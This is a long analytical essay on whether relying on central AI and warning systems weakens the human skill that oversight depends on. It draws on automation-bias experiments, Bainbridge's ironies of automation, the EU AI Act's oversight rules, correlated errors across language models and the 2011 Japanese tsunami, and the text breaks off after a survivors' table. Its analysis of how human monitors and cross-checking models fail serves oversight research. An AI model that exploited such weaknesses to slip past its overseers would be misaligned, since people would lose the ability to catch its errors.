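# Does centralized AI decision support erode the local competence that human oversight depends on?

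## What is being asked, and what human oversight requires

A woman lives beside a stream in a town where the national weather agency sends flood warnings to every phone. It has rained since noon. From her kitchen she can see that the water has turned brown, covered the stones she uses as a crossing and begun to carry branches. Her phone shows no warning. She has to decide whether to rely on the lack of a warning or on what she sees in the stream, and if she concludes that she is in danger, whether to leave and by which road.

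The agency's warning service is an example of centralized decision support, in which one system or agency supplies forecasts, diagnoses or recommendations to many people in many places. An AI model that reads scans for hundreds of hospitals is another. The woman at her window needs local competence, the ability of people on the spot to judge a situation and act without the central system. Usually the two do not conflict, and she does well to believe the agency, because it has radar and river gauges and she has only the view from her window. But a central system can make the same mistake in every valley at once, and the people best placed to notice are the ones who have come to rely on it. If years of good warnings have left them unable to read a stream, or unwilling to trust their own reading, they will not correct the mistake.

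Writers on AI now worry that doctors, lawyers and programmers who rely on it will lose the competence to oversee it. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece of July 2026, argues that people stay competent to oversee a system by practising the task, which the AI now does instead. It concludes that better AI can weaken oversight. The argument is plausible, but its central example is a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, writes none, and at some point loses the feel for what a contract has left out. Whether this happens, how quickly and to whom are empirical questions. Before turning to the evidence, it helps to separate the different things that "oversight" and "losing competence" can each mean.

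### The steps of oversight

Human oversight means that people notice, diagnose and correct a system's errors, and have the authority and time to do so. Having a person present is not enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, starts from the claim that organizations put a human "in the loop" but rarely ask whether that person can do what the role demands.

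The overseer has to notice that something is wrong. At the window, this means seeing the water cover the crossing stones and knowing that an afternoon's rain does not usually cover them. A newcomer sees the same water but has nothing to compare it with. Researchers who study how people work with machines use the term "situation awareness" for perceiving and understanding the relevant state of one's surroundings. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people lose it when they move from doing a task to watching it being done.

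Then she has to work out what is wrong. The agency may have stayed silent because its gauges show that the stream will peak below the bank. The cloudburst may have fallen between two gauges, or the phone mast may be down. To tell these apart, she needs to know something about both streams and warning systems. She also needs a better action than the one the system implies. Walking up the hill path is better than driving over the low bridge, and she has to know that before the bridge is under water.

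Oversight also requires authority and time. Nobody can forbid the woman to leave her own house, but she may have only minutes to do it. A junior doctor who doubts an AI reading of a scan may have all afternoon to consider it but no authority to overrule it. Authority and time depend on rank, staffing and workload. Practice cannot provide either, though a practised person needs less time because they notice and diagnose problems faster.

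An overseer must get through every step to correct an error, so small weaknesses compound. Suppose she succeeds at each of the four steps (noticing, diagnosing, knowing a better action, and being free to take it in time) nine times in ten, given success at the earlier ones. Her catch rate, the share of the system's errors that she notices and corrects, is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Because this rate combines all four steps, a low one does not show which step failed. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated permission requests stop attending to what they approve. Experts can suffer from this as easily as beginners, so a study showing that people miss errors does not by itself show that they lack skill.

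The World Economic Forum piece sets a demanding test for overseers, which is whether they could still do the job without the AI. This tests unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task when the system is absent, and a good overseer may not need to pass it. Checking is often easier than doing. The woman, for example, can see that the stream is leaving its bed without being able to forecast its peak. But sometimes checking is hardly easier. If a fluent contract lacks a clause, nothing on the page arouses suspicion, and only a reader who could have drafted the contract will notice the omission. How closely the catch rate follows unaided performance therefore depends on the task, so measuring one is not a substitute for measuring the other.

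### Deference, deskilling and never-skilling

Suppose the woman and her neighbours on both sides all stay in their kitchens, for different reasons that someone on the road could not see. She can read the stream well, but she relies on her phone, which has given no warning. The old man on her left fished the stream as a boy and could once read it, but after twenty years of reliable warnings he no longer can. The couple on her right arrived after the warning service began and never learned how.

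The woman's case is deference, because she has the skill but follows the system anyway. The old man's is deskilling, the loss of a skill through disuse. The couple's is never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because a system did the work during the years when they would have learned it. Disaster researchers use the term "information dependence" when residents do not act until official information arrives, which describes all three houses. Writers on AI in medicine discuss deskilling and never-skilling together. According to *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Berzin and Topol introduced both risks along with a third, mis-skilling, in which a person's competence is distorted by absorbing a system's errors. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms for doctors in training. Mis-skilling begins with deference to a wrong answer and ends as a bad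 habit, so evidence on deference is relevant to it too.

Deference and deskilling require different evidence. A researcher can show deference within minutes by giving people the same events with and without the system and finding that they miss events with it that they catch without it. To show deskilling, the researcher has to measure people's unaided performance before they start using the system and again after months or years, then compare the change with that of similar people who did not use it. Comparing users with non-users only once is not enough, because weaker performers may have been more likely to adopt the system.

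Never-skilling is harder to see, because the learner has no earlier score to fall from. A student who trains with an AI system may improve every month and still end up much less skilled than ordinary training would have made her. Detecting the shortfall requires a comparison with newcomers who trained without the system, with both groups working unaided at the end. Liu and colleagues, whose proposal JMIR reports, suggest some ways this might happen: the AI supplies answers, so the student never builds the reasoning; the student does not learn when to trust an output and when to verify it; and the student loses the habit of monitoring her own thinking. These are hypotheses, but the second would directly weaken the noticing step.

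These cases need different remedies. A better display might be enough for the woman, and some practice might bring the old man's skill back, but the couple would need someone to teach them from the beginning. A town can also lose its local competence without any resident forgetting anything, if the people who know the stream die or move away and their successors know only the phone. A study that follows individuals over time would not detect this loss.

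### Automation bias

Psychologists have mostly studied deference to machines under the name automation bias, which means following a system's wrong advice or failing to act because the system gave no alarm. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on five experiments, Skitka calls the first a commission error and the second an omission error. A driver who follows the navigation system into a closed road makes a commission error, and the woman who stays put because her phone is silent makes an omission error.

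One of Skitka's experiments shows how to isolate the effect. Eighty undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Some had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended a response; the others had only the gauges and the map. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the instruments were always right. The aid did not announce six of the events. Students without an aid responded to 97 per cent of these, while students with it responded to 65 per cent. Skitka also reports an average of 2.44 misses, which would put the second figure nearer 59 per cent, but the gap is large either way. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students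 followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed any of them.

These students had trained for the task that same day and flew for little more than an hour, far too short a time for any skill to decay. The unaided group had the same preparation and could detect the events, so the aided group's failures were almost entirely due to deference. The experiment offers no evidence that anyone lost a skill or failed to acquire one, and writers who cite such results as proof of deskilling are misusing them.

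### Why good results reveal little about the person

The students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 per cent of all events, against 83.68 per cent for those without it. A manager who saw only these totals would rightly conclude that the aid had improved the crew's overall performance, but would not see the missed events.

A little arithmetic shows why this is general. Let *s* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *c* the person's catch rate, and *f* the share of right outputs that the person wrongly overrides. The accuracy of the two together is

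*A* = *s*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *s*)*c*

If a system is right in 95 per cent of cases, an overseer who approves everything catches no errors (*c* = 0) and overrides no right answers (*f* = 0), so the pair scores 95 per cent. An excellent overseer who catches 60 per cent of the errors and never overrides a right answer raises the score by only three points, to 98. The overseer who approves everything could be incapable of doing the task alone or could be an expert who has stopped checking, and the score would be the same. As the system's accuracy, *s*, approaches 1, the term containing *c* shrinks towards zero, so the joint results reveal less about the person. Skitka's students came close to this pattern, with a score almost identical to that of their aid, which was right on 88 per cent of events.

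Oakley (2026), in *Never-Skilling*, a newsletter piece on medical training, concludes that young doctors who train with AI can look competent for as long as the AI is there. Asking them how confident they feel does not help much. Tsim and colleagues cite research in which people who relied more on AI became worse at detecting its errors while their confidence held steady. They also cite a 2019 study by Cleary and colleagues in which at least 95 per cent of 157 first-year medical students overrated their own performance with simulated patients. Good results with AI do not show that skill has decayed either, so anyone who suspects decay has to test people without the system.

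### What European law requires of overseers

Lawmakers already assume that competent overseers exist. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include safety components in transport and other critical infrastructure, AI in robot-assisted surgery, and software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan.

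Two articles carry the requirement. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, the firms that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseers to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
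- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum uses.

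According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers, the organizations that use a system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and support them. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

The two articles cover noticing, interpreting and authority fairly well. They only imply that the person must also know what to do instead, since a person can hardly reverse an output well without a better one. The larger gap is that Article 26 treats competence as something a person has on the day of assignment, and neither article requires anyone to test unaided performance or keep skills in practice. The World Economic Forum piece rightly objects that the Act assumes a stable relation between what people can do and what machines can do.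 Awareness of automation bias is also a weak remedy by itself. In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, an explicit lesson about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. The articles also don't cover the woman at her window, since they concern people to whom an organization has assigned oversight.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. Lawmakers cited late technical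 standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies had published one of these standards, on quality management, by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

The same regulation loosened a duty already in force. Article 4 had required every provider and deployer to ensure that staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They must now take measures to support that literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

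## Theory of how reliable systems weaken the people who check them

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that overseeing an automated system can erode the overseer's competence, and that the danger grows as the system improves. The AI Act, by contrast, treats competence as something overseers already have when they start the job. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Most later writing, including the work on AI, starts from her five-page paper.

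### Bainbridge's argument

Engineers automate a plant partly because they think operators are slow and unreliable. They automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator usually has to watch the automatic controls and take over when they fail.

Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Fine timing fades without use, so an operator who has spent years watching may control the plant like a beginner. She will also struggle to tell whether a gauge is swinging because of a fault in the plant or her own clumsy corrections. Because she takes over only when something has gone wrong, she needs more skill than usual.

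The operator also needs enough knowledge of the plant to work out what is wrong. People recall knowledge more easily the more often they use it, and Bainbridge held that this kind of knowledge develops only when people act on it and see the result. Classroom teaching is therefore a poor substitute for running the plant. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Deskilling would weaken these experienced operators, and they would have no skilled replacements because newcomers would never have learned the work (never-skilling).

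Even an operator who has lost no skill is at a disadvantage when she has to respond to an alarm at once, because she knows little about the current state of the plant. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Laboratory studies have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic controls may also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

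Bainbridge's most serious irony applies even when operators keep their skills. Engineers install a computer because it makes decisions better than the operators do, then ask the operators to check its decisions. The operators cannot repeat the computer's calculations in time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is unclear what basis they have for judging the result. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". She also concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

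Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". But Bainbridge based her case on studies of memory, attention and process control, and did not follow any group of operators to measure what they lost. One of her claims can also be true when another is false. An operator may lose manual skill and still diagnose faults well, which is why later researchers tested pilots on several skills separately.

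### When a better system leaves more errors

Even if people get worse at checking as systems get better, the system and its overseer together may still let fewer errors through. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases and its overseer catches 80 per cent of the errors, so two get through. If a new system is wrong in only four cases, fewer than two errors will get through as long as the overseer still catches more than half of them.

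| System's errors per 100 cases | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 4 | 40% | 2.4 |

Write *e* for the system's error rate and *c* for the catch rate. The share of cases that end in error is *e*(1 − *c*). Setting this equal for the old system (1) and the new one (2) gives the catch rate at which the improvement is worth nothing:

*c*₂ = 1 − (*e*₁/*e*₂)(1 − *c*₁)

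With the numbers above, the gain disappears when the catch rate falls to 1 − 2.5 × 0.2, or 50 per cent, because a system that makes two and a half times fewer errors lets the overseer miss two and a half times as large a share of them. Better overseers have less room to slip. If the old catch rate was 95 per cent, the gain disappears at 87.5 per cent.

Weakening cannot cancel the gain if the new system is wrong in two or fewer cases per 100. The formula then gives a break-even catch rate of zero or below, so even an overseer who approves everything lets through no more errors than the old pair did. Bainbridge's worry therefore matters most for average accuracy when the system has improved, but not by enough to replace a good overseer.

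All this assumes that overseers never spoil correct output. If they wrongly override a share *f* of it, they add (1 − *e*)*f* errors. Suppose the original overseer spoiled 2 per cent of the correct outputs. She and the old system then made 3.8 errors per 100 cases, while an overseer of the new system who catches only 40 per cent of its errors but spoils nothing leaves 2.4. An overseer who has lost skill but still intervenes often could do much worse. If she catches 50 per cent of the new system's errors, she fixes two per 100 cases, so she does net harm if she spoils more than two of the 96 correct outputs.

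An overseer's catch rate can fall without any loss of skill. Suppose the old system made ten errors, eight obvious and two subtle, and the overseer caught only the obvious ones. If the new system eliminates six of the obvious errors, two of each kind remain. Her catch rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent although her skill is unchanged, and two errors still get through. To detect a change in her skill, researchers have to test her on the same errors before and after the system changes.

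### What centralization adds

The examples so far have involved one system and one overseer. Suppose instead that 20 districts each make their own flood forecast, and that each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average, two districts are wrong on each occasion, and the chance that ten or more are wrong together is about seven in a million. If a national agency replaces these forecasts with a single shared one that is wrong 5 per cent of the time, it halves the error rate, but all 20 districts are then wrong together on one occasion in 20.

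The contrast is less extreme in practice, because local forecasters are never fully independent. They see the same storm and learn from the same textbooks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors. If the correlation between districts is 0.2, the chance of ten or more failing together is about 3.5 per cent under a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial), compared with seven in a million if they were independent. All 20 would still fail together only about four times in 100,000, far less often than under centralization.

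Errors in all 20 districts at once do more harm than the same number of errors spread over time. When only two districts are wrong, the other 18 can send boats and ambulances, and a forecaster who sees a different forecast next door has a reason to look again. A shared error, such as Japan's first tsunami warning in March 2011, which put the waves far too low, removes both safeguards, so each district depends on its own people to catch the mistake. If people in each district catch 60 per cent of the shared forecast's errors, independently of one another, an average of eight districts fail when the forecast does. If reliance on the forecast has cut the catch rate to 10 per cent everywhere, the average rises to 18.

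Computer scientists call the use of one algorithm by many decision-makers "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even without a shock that hits every user at once, which is the usual fear. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that firm ranked the candidates itself, it might spot someone the algorithm had undervalued.

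The theorem has two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its second choice. The firm that hires second must also get a better candidate, on average, when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does best to adopt whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if neither used it.

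This does not apply directly to flood warnings. The firms compete for the same candidates, whereas one district can act on a forecast without making it less useful to another, and in the example above sharing the forecast halved the average error. Even in hiring, the loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derived an upper bound on the loss in a related hiring model and concluded that the risk to overall welfare did not seem grave.

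Raghavan has since taken a milder view. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They point out that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to find and remove, and a forecasting agency could similarly argue that one model is easier to repair than 20. The objection they take most seriously is that monoculture throws away the information in a variety of judgements. In principle a central body could recover that information by combining many algorithms into one, though they doubt this is feasible.

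### Whether other models can do the checking

People's ability to catch AI errors matters less if different AI models can catch one another's, which depends on the models making different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors weaken this kind of oversight because a model grading another marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake.

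Correlated errors quickly reduce the benefit of averaging more forecasters. If *n* forecasters of equal quality have errors with correlation *ρ*, averaging them is only as good as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between small models estimating quantities, so 30 of them are equivalent to about 1.65 independent models. Thirty people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 4.4 independent people.

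Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A judge who could tell which model was right would have done much better than the vote, but recognizing the right answer is the competence in question. When every model is wrong, choosing among them cannot help. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17, or 5.2 per cent. The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was 2.3 per cent. Newer models may well solve those 17 problems, but Chen's method shows why checking models in pairs can understate how often they all fail.

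The correlation between two model families' errors can be low in one study and high in another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found that most shared their error patterns almost completely, but the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports a correlation of 0.74 for versions of the same two model families on 568 forecasting questions. An organization that wants one model to check another therefore has to measure their shared errors on its own task, which requires known right answers.

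### How much skill a firm would choose to keep

None of this explains why an employer would let its overseers weaken. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, treat skill as an investment and ask when a profit-seeking firm would pay for it. Their model covers two periods and has four main quantities:

- the worker's skill, *s*, measured as the share of tasks she completes correctly without AI;
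- the AI's capability, *α*, the same measure for the AI when it works;
- the failure probability, *π*, the chance that the AI cannot do the work alone and the worker has to;
- the engagement, *h*, from 0 to 1, which is how much of the work the firm routes through the worker.

They concentrate on workers who are less skilled than the AI. While the AI works, engaging such a worker lowers output to *α* + *δh*(*s* − *α*), where *δ* is the weight of her interventions. When the AI fails, output is simply *s*. The firm gives up output now to have a better fallback later. Skill changes between periods according to

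*s*(next) = *s* + (1 − *π*)[*h*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*](*α* − *s*)

Here *φ* is the speed of learning and *γ* the speed of erosion. The learning part, *φhπ*(1 − *π*)(*α* − *s*), rests on the assumption that people learn most from an AI that works often enough to learn from and fails often enough to give them practice. Skill holds steady when *h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*). With *φ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.3, values from one of Singh and colleagues' illustrations, a worker whose AI fails 45 per cent of the time keeps her skill if she is 57 per cent engaged. If it fails 5 per cent of the time, she needs to be 92 per cent engaged. The equation expresses Bainbridge's irony, since rarer failures reduce both the need for the skill and the practice that maintains it.

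When AI becomes more reliable, a firm whose workers cannot leave engages them less. It engages the least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and because a better fallback costs less in wages when built from a low level. Greater future AI capability doesn't change how much the firm engages its workers, because their skill matters only when the AI is down. In the last period the firm engages none of them, because there is no future to prepare for.

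The results change if workers can move between two firms that pay the same wages. Workers prefer jobs that build skill, so firms use engagement to attract them, and in the last period firms may concentrate on the most skilled workers below the AI's level. A more capable AI then leads firms to engage workers more, and engagement can peak when the AI is moderately reliable. But workers can take their skill to the other firm. If they respond only weakly to the chance to learn, firms invest no more than a firm whose workers cannot leave, and often less. In one numerical example, only one firm trains its workers, and it earns less per worker than the other (7.47 against 7.73).

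The model assumes much of what Bainbridge set out to explain, because skill erosion is built into its equation. Singh and colleagues chose the parameters to illustrate the results, not to fit measured skill loss. More important for oversight, the worker takes over automatically whenever the AI fails, without anyone having to notice the failure. The model therefore describes a replacement worker better than an overseer. It also counts only the firm's revenue and wages, not the harm to patients or residents when the fallback is weak, so a firm that followed its recommendations could still keep less skill than the public would want.

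Bastani and Cachon, in a working paper summarized by Singh and colleagues, find that as AI becomes more reliable, paying people to stay vigilant becomes so expensive that a firm may prefer a less reliable system. A likely reason is that the firm has to pay for more checks to catch each error. If the system errs once in ten cases, a careful checker finds an error about every ten checks, but if it errs once in a thousand, the firm pays for about a thousand checks per error.

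### The case for letting skill go

Perhaps none of this is a problem, since people have given up many skills without regret. In an *Atlantic* essay that Bownds (2025) quotes in *The Age of De-Skilling*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah observes that human capability lies partly in networks of people. No one person knows how to make a pencil, which takes foresters, miners, chemists and others. If a system is more accurate than the experts, and something other than an expert can check it, keeping the experts in practice seems wasteful.

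Practising on real cases without the AI can cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose an AI misreads 1 per cent of scans and a doctor working alone misreads 10 per cent. Each scan she reads alone for practice, with nobody correcting her, adds an expected 0.09 errors. If practice raises the share of the AI's errors she catches from zero to 50 per cent, it prevents 0.005 errors per routine scan. Practice then reduces total errors only if each practice scan keeps her skill up for more than 18 routine ones. Simulators and old scans avoid the added errors but still take up her time.

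*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on the objector's side. AI systems have overtaken expert baselines on many well-defined tasks, often within a year or two of scoring far below them. Meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. Adding a person to an AI system also does not reliably help. Singh and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which human-AI combinations often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was the stronger partner. In terms of the break-even formula, this means that people spoiled more correct answers than they caught wrong ones.

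The calculator studies suggest that a tool need not destroy skill, but they don't show that losing skill is harmless. A calculator also almost never gives a wrong answer to the sum a student has keyed in. The pencil example is a better argument that lost skill does not matter, though it depends on the foresters still knowing forestry. A network can function without any one person's knowledge if somebody else has it, but a shared system can remove the same skill from every part of the network at once.

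The objection therefore depends heavily on having "other means" of checking, which exist in some places. Bainbridge wanted automatic alarms for rare faults and automatic shutdown where stopping is cheap and simple. For failures too fast for any human response, she wanted a reliable automatic one. If engineers could not provide it and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. An independent check must fail for different reasons from the system, which rules out a second model with the same blind spots. Where such a check works, the objection largely succeeds, and making people practise the old task adds little.

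Listing things that AI cannot do is a poor way to defend local skill. Margondai and colleagues name novel reasoning among the advantages that people keep, but add that these have been shrinking on one benchmark after another. On GAIA, a test of questions that people find simple, people scored 92 per cent at its release in 2023 and OpenAI's GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15 per cent, but AI agents have since improved substantially.

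### What people on the spot know

A better defence is that the woman at her window has information the agency's model lacks. She may reason far less well than the model, but she can see the stream. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the general argument in 1945, against central economic planning. He argued that each person knows particular circumstances that no central authority can collect in full, and that others can benefit from this knowledge only if decisions are "left to him or are made with his active cooperation" (quoted in *Crowd Capital in Governance Contexts*, 2017). *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) stresses his further points that such knowledge is often tacit, so its owner cannot easily put it into a report, and that circumstances change, so a report may arrive too late. A cloudburst between two gauges is one such circumstance.

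Someone could accept all of this and still object that the agency can install more gauges, or ask residents what they see, and leave the judgement to the model. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a paper on film recommendations, cites work by Ibrahim and colleagues showing that when people know something an algorithm does not, it can be better to ask them for that information than for a complete forecast. People may also use their information badly. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which contextual information about patients helped radiologists, but AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and combined them badly with their own knowledge.

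The reply therefore supports a narrower competence than Bainbridge's operators needed. The woman only has to recognize that brown water over the crossing stones is worth reporting, and to leave without waiting for an answer if there is no time. The couple next door would not think to report it, and an agency can hardly ask residents about every sign that might matter. More sensors and better questions would reduce what residents need to know, but in a fast flood, or with the phone mast down, they would still have to judge the danger and act on their own.

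Reliance on the system may also damage the information residents report. *You Know What You Will Like* cites a 2021 study by Fügener and colleagues, which found that people advised by an AI can lose the "unique human knowledge" that makes a group worth consulting. If residents look at the forecast before they look at the stream, and report what the forecast has led them to expect, reports from every valley will repeat the agency's own forecast, and the agency may mistake them for confirmation.

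## Interviews with disaster survivors

If the theory is right, people who live with good official forecasts will come to wait for them. Toshitaka Katada, a disaster researcher at Gunma University in Japan, believed he had seen this happen. *Provision of evacuation information and evacuation behavior of residents* (2005) draws on surveys of residents that he worked on after several floods, including one in Niigata Prefecture. In every survey, residents filled the comments space with complaints about the government, writing that they could not leave in time because nobody had told them to. Yet many had stayed at home through continuous heavy rain while the water rose and the rivers flooded.

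Every survey also showed that most residents stayed put when an evacuation order did come, although quite a few said they would have left if they had been told. Katada called such residents excessively dependent on information. He thought they had left the whole response to the government and feared that more detailed and timely information would only make more of them wait for it.

His two findings fit together less well than they seem to. People who depended on official information would stay without an order and leave with one, but most of these residents stayed either way. Katada attributes this to "normalcy bias", the tendency to treat a dangerous situation as an ordinary one. He thinks the residents stay because they cannot bring themselves to decide whether to leave, and waiting for information lets them put the decision off. When the order arrives, they find other reasons to stay,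 such as that the last evacuation proved unnecessary or that the neighbours have not moved. But if waiting is mainly an excuse, it is not obvious why better information would make people wait more. Katada's article gives no figures and no comparison with places that had poorer warnings, so his fear was still a hypothesis, which later researchers studied using questionnaires.

Katada suggested a more specific mechanism in a newspaper interview, Kurosawa's *INTERVIEW/ Toshitaka Katada* (2013). People who have learned to leave when ordered, but not to judge for themselves, infer that they need not leave when there is no order. This inference is logically invalid, but it is often a reasonable guess about danger. Suppose that what the woman sees from her window points to a 20 per cent chance of a flood, and that the agency sends phone warnings for 95 per cent of floods and never gives a false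 alarm. If she gets no warning, the chance falls to about 1 per cent, and she can reasonably stay. But if the storms that cause floods also knock out the phone mast half the time, the chance of a flood when she gets no warning is nearly 12 per cent. Someone who has learned only that no warning means safety will not think to ask whether the mast is working.

Katada later extended the argument to levees. A levee that can hold back a once-in-a-century flood also stops the small ones, and in his view residents then lose the know-how that earlier generations had passed down. In this report's terms, that is mostly never-skilling. The death tolls in the same article are a good reason not to regret the levees. Natural disasters commonly killed thousands of people a year in Japan until a typhoon in 1959, after which the government reformed its disaster law. In recent decades, they have killed fewer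 than 100 people in every year but two. If even part of that fall is due to central protection, it has saved a great many people, and the remaining worry is the rare disaster that exceeds what the planners allowed for.

### The warning of 11 March 2011

One of those two years was 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast of Japan at 14:46 on 11 March. Around 20,000 people died or went missing, most of them in the tsunami that followed. The Japan Meteorological Agency, the only body that may issue tsunami warnings to the Japanese public, issued one within about three minutes. *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (Ozaki, 2011) explains that the agency could be this fast because it had already simulated more than 100,000 tsunamis. When an earthquake occurs, the agency's computers estimate its location and magnitude, find the closest matches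 in the database of simulations and read off a wave height for each stretch of coast.

The quick method's magnitude estimate of 7.9 was too low. According to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013), the method measures shaking with periods of up to about five seconds, which hardly increases once an earthquake passes magnitude 8. The agency considered the figure appropriate because researchers had expected an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area. A slower, more accurate calculation should have followed within 15 minutes, but the shaking had exceeded the range of most of the instruments it needed.

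| Time | Forecast for Iwate | Forecast for Miyagi |
|---|---|---|
| 14:49–14:50 | 3 m | 6 m |
| 15:14 | 6 m | over 10 m |
| 15:30–15:31 | over 10 m | over 10 m |

Waves of 10 to 20 metres reached most of the towns discussed below between about 15:20 and 15:35. The agency revised its warning at 15:14, after a buoy about 10 km offshore recorded a sudden rise in the sea. Ozaki notes that such buoys gave only five to ten minutes' notice of the large waves. A pressure gauge on the sea floor farther out had measured a tsunami of 2 metres at 14:55 and 5.2 metres at 15:00, at least 20 minutes before those parts of the wave reached the coast. The agency received these data in real time but had no established procedure for using them to update warnings. A better central system could therefore have corrected this error without help from anyone on the shore.

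People on the shore had their own evidence of danger, because the ground shook hard for at least two to three minutes. Anyone who knew that long or strong shaking is a natural warning sign could have started uphill before the agency finished its first estimate. Residents may have ignored the shaking because they trusted the forecast. Cyranoski's *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* (2011) reports that an agency official came close to saying so that August, when he acknowledged that the mistaken forecast "led to a slow evacuation".

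### What the survivors said

The interviews support that account only in part. Ando, Ishida and colleagues (2013, *Interviewing insights regarding the fatalities*) interviewed 150 survivors in six coastal cities in April and June 2011, mostly in places where people could walk to safe ground in 5 to 20 minutes. Nearly all (97 per cent) said the shaking was the strongest and longest they had ever felt, but only 31 per cent went to higher ground as soon as it stopped.

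Many people never received the forecast, so they could not have deferred to it. The earthquake had cut the power to televisions, and the town loudspeakers echoed. No warning reached 42 per cent of the survivors, and most people never received the later, higher forecasts.

Of the 103 people who did not leave at once, 47 said they had expected a small wave and 40 said they had gone to check on family or neighbours. The second group may have judged the danger correctly but put someone else first. Ando and colleagues also list the reasons that 52 people gave for expecting a small wave, and some people gave two.

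| Reason for expecting a small wave | People, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| The tsunami of 1960 | 27 |
| Earlier repeated warnings | 22 |
| Nearby breakwaters | 17 |
| That day's warning | 4 |
| Other tsunamis | 4 |

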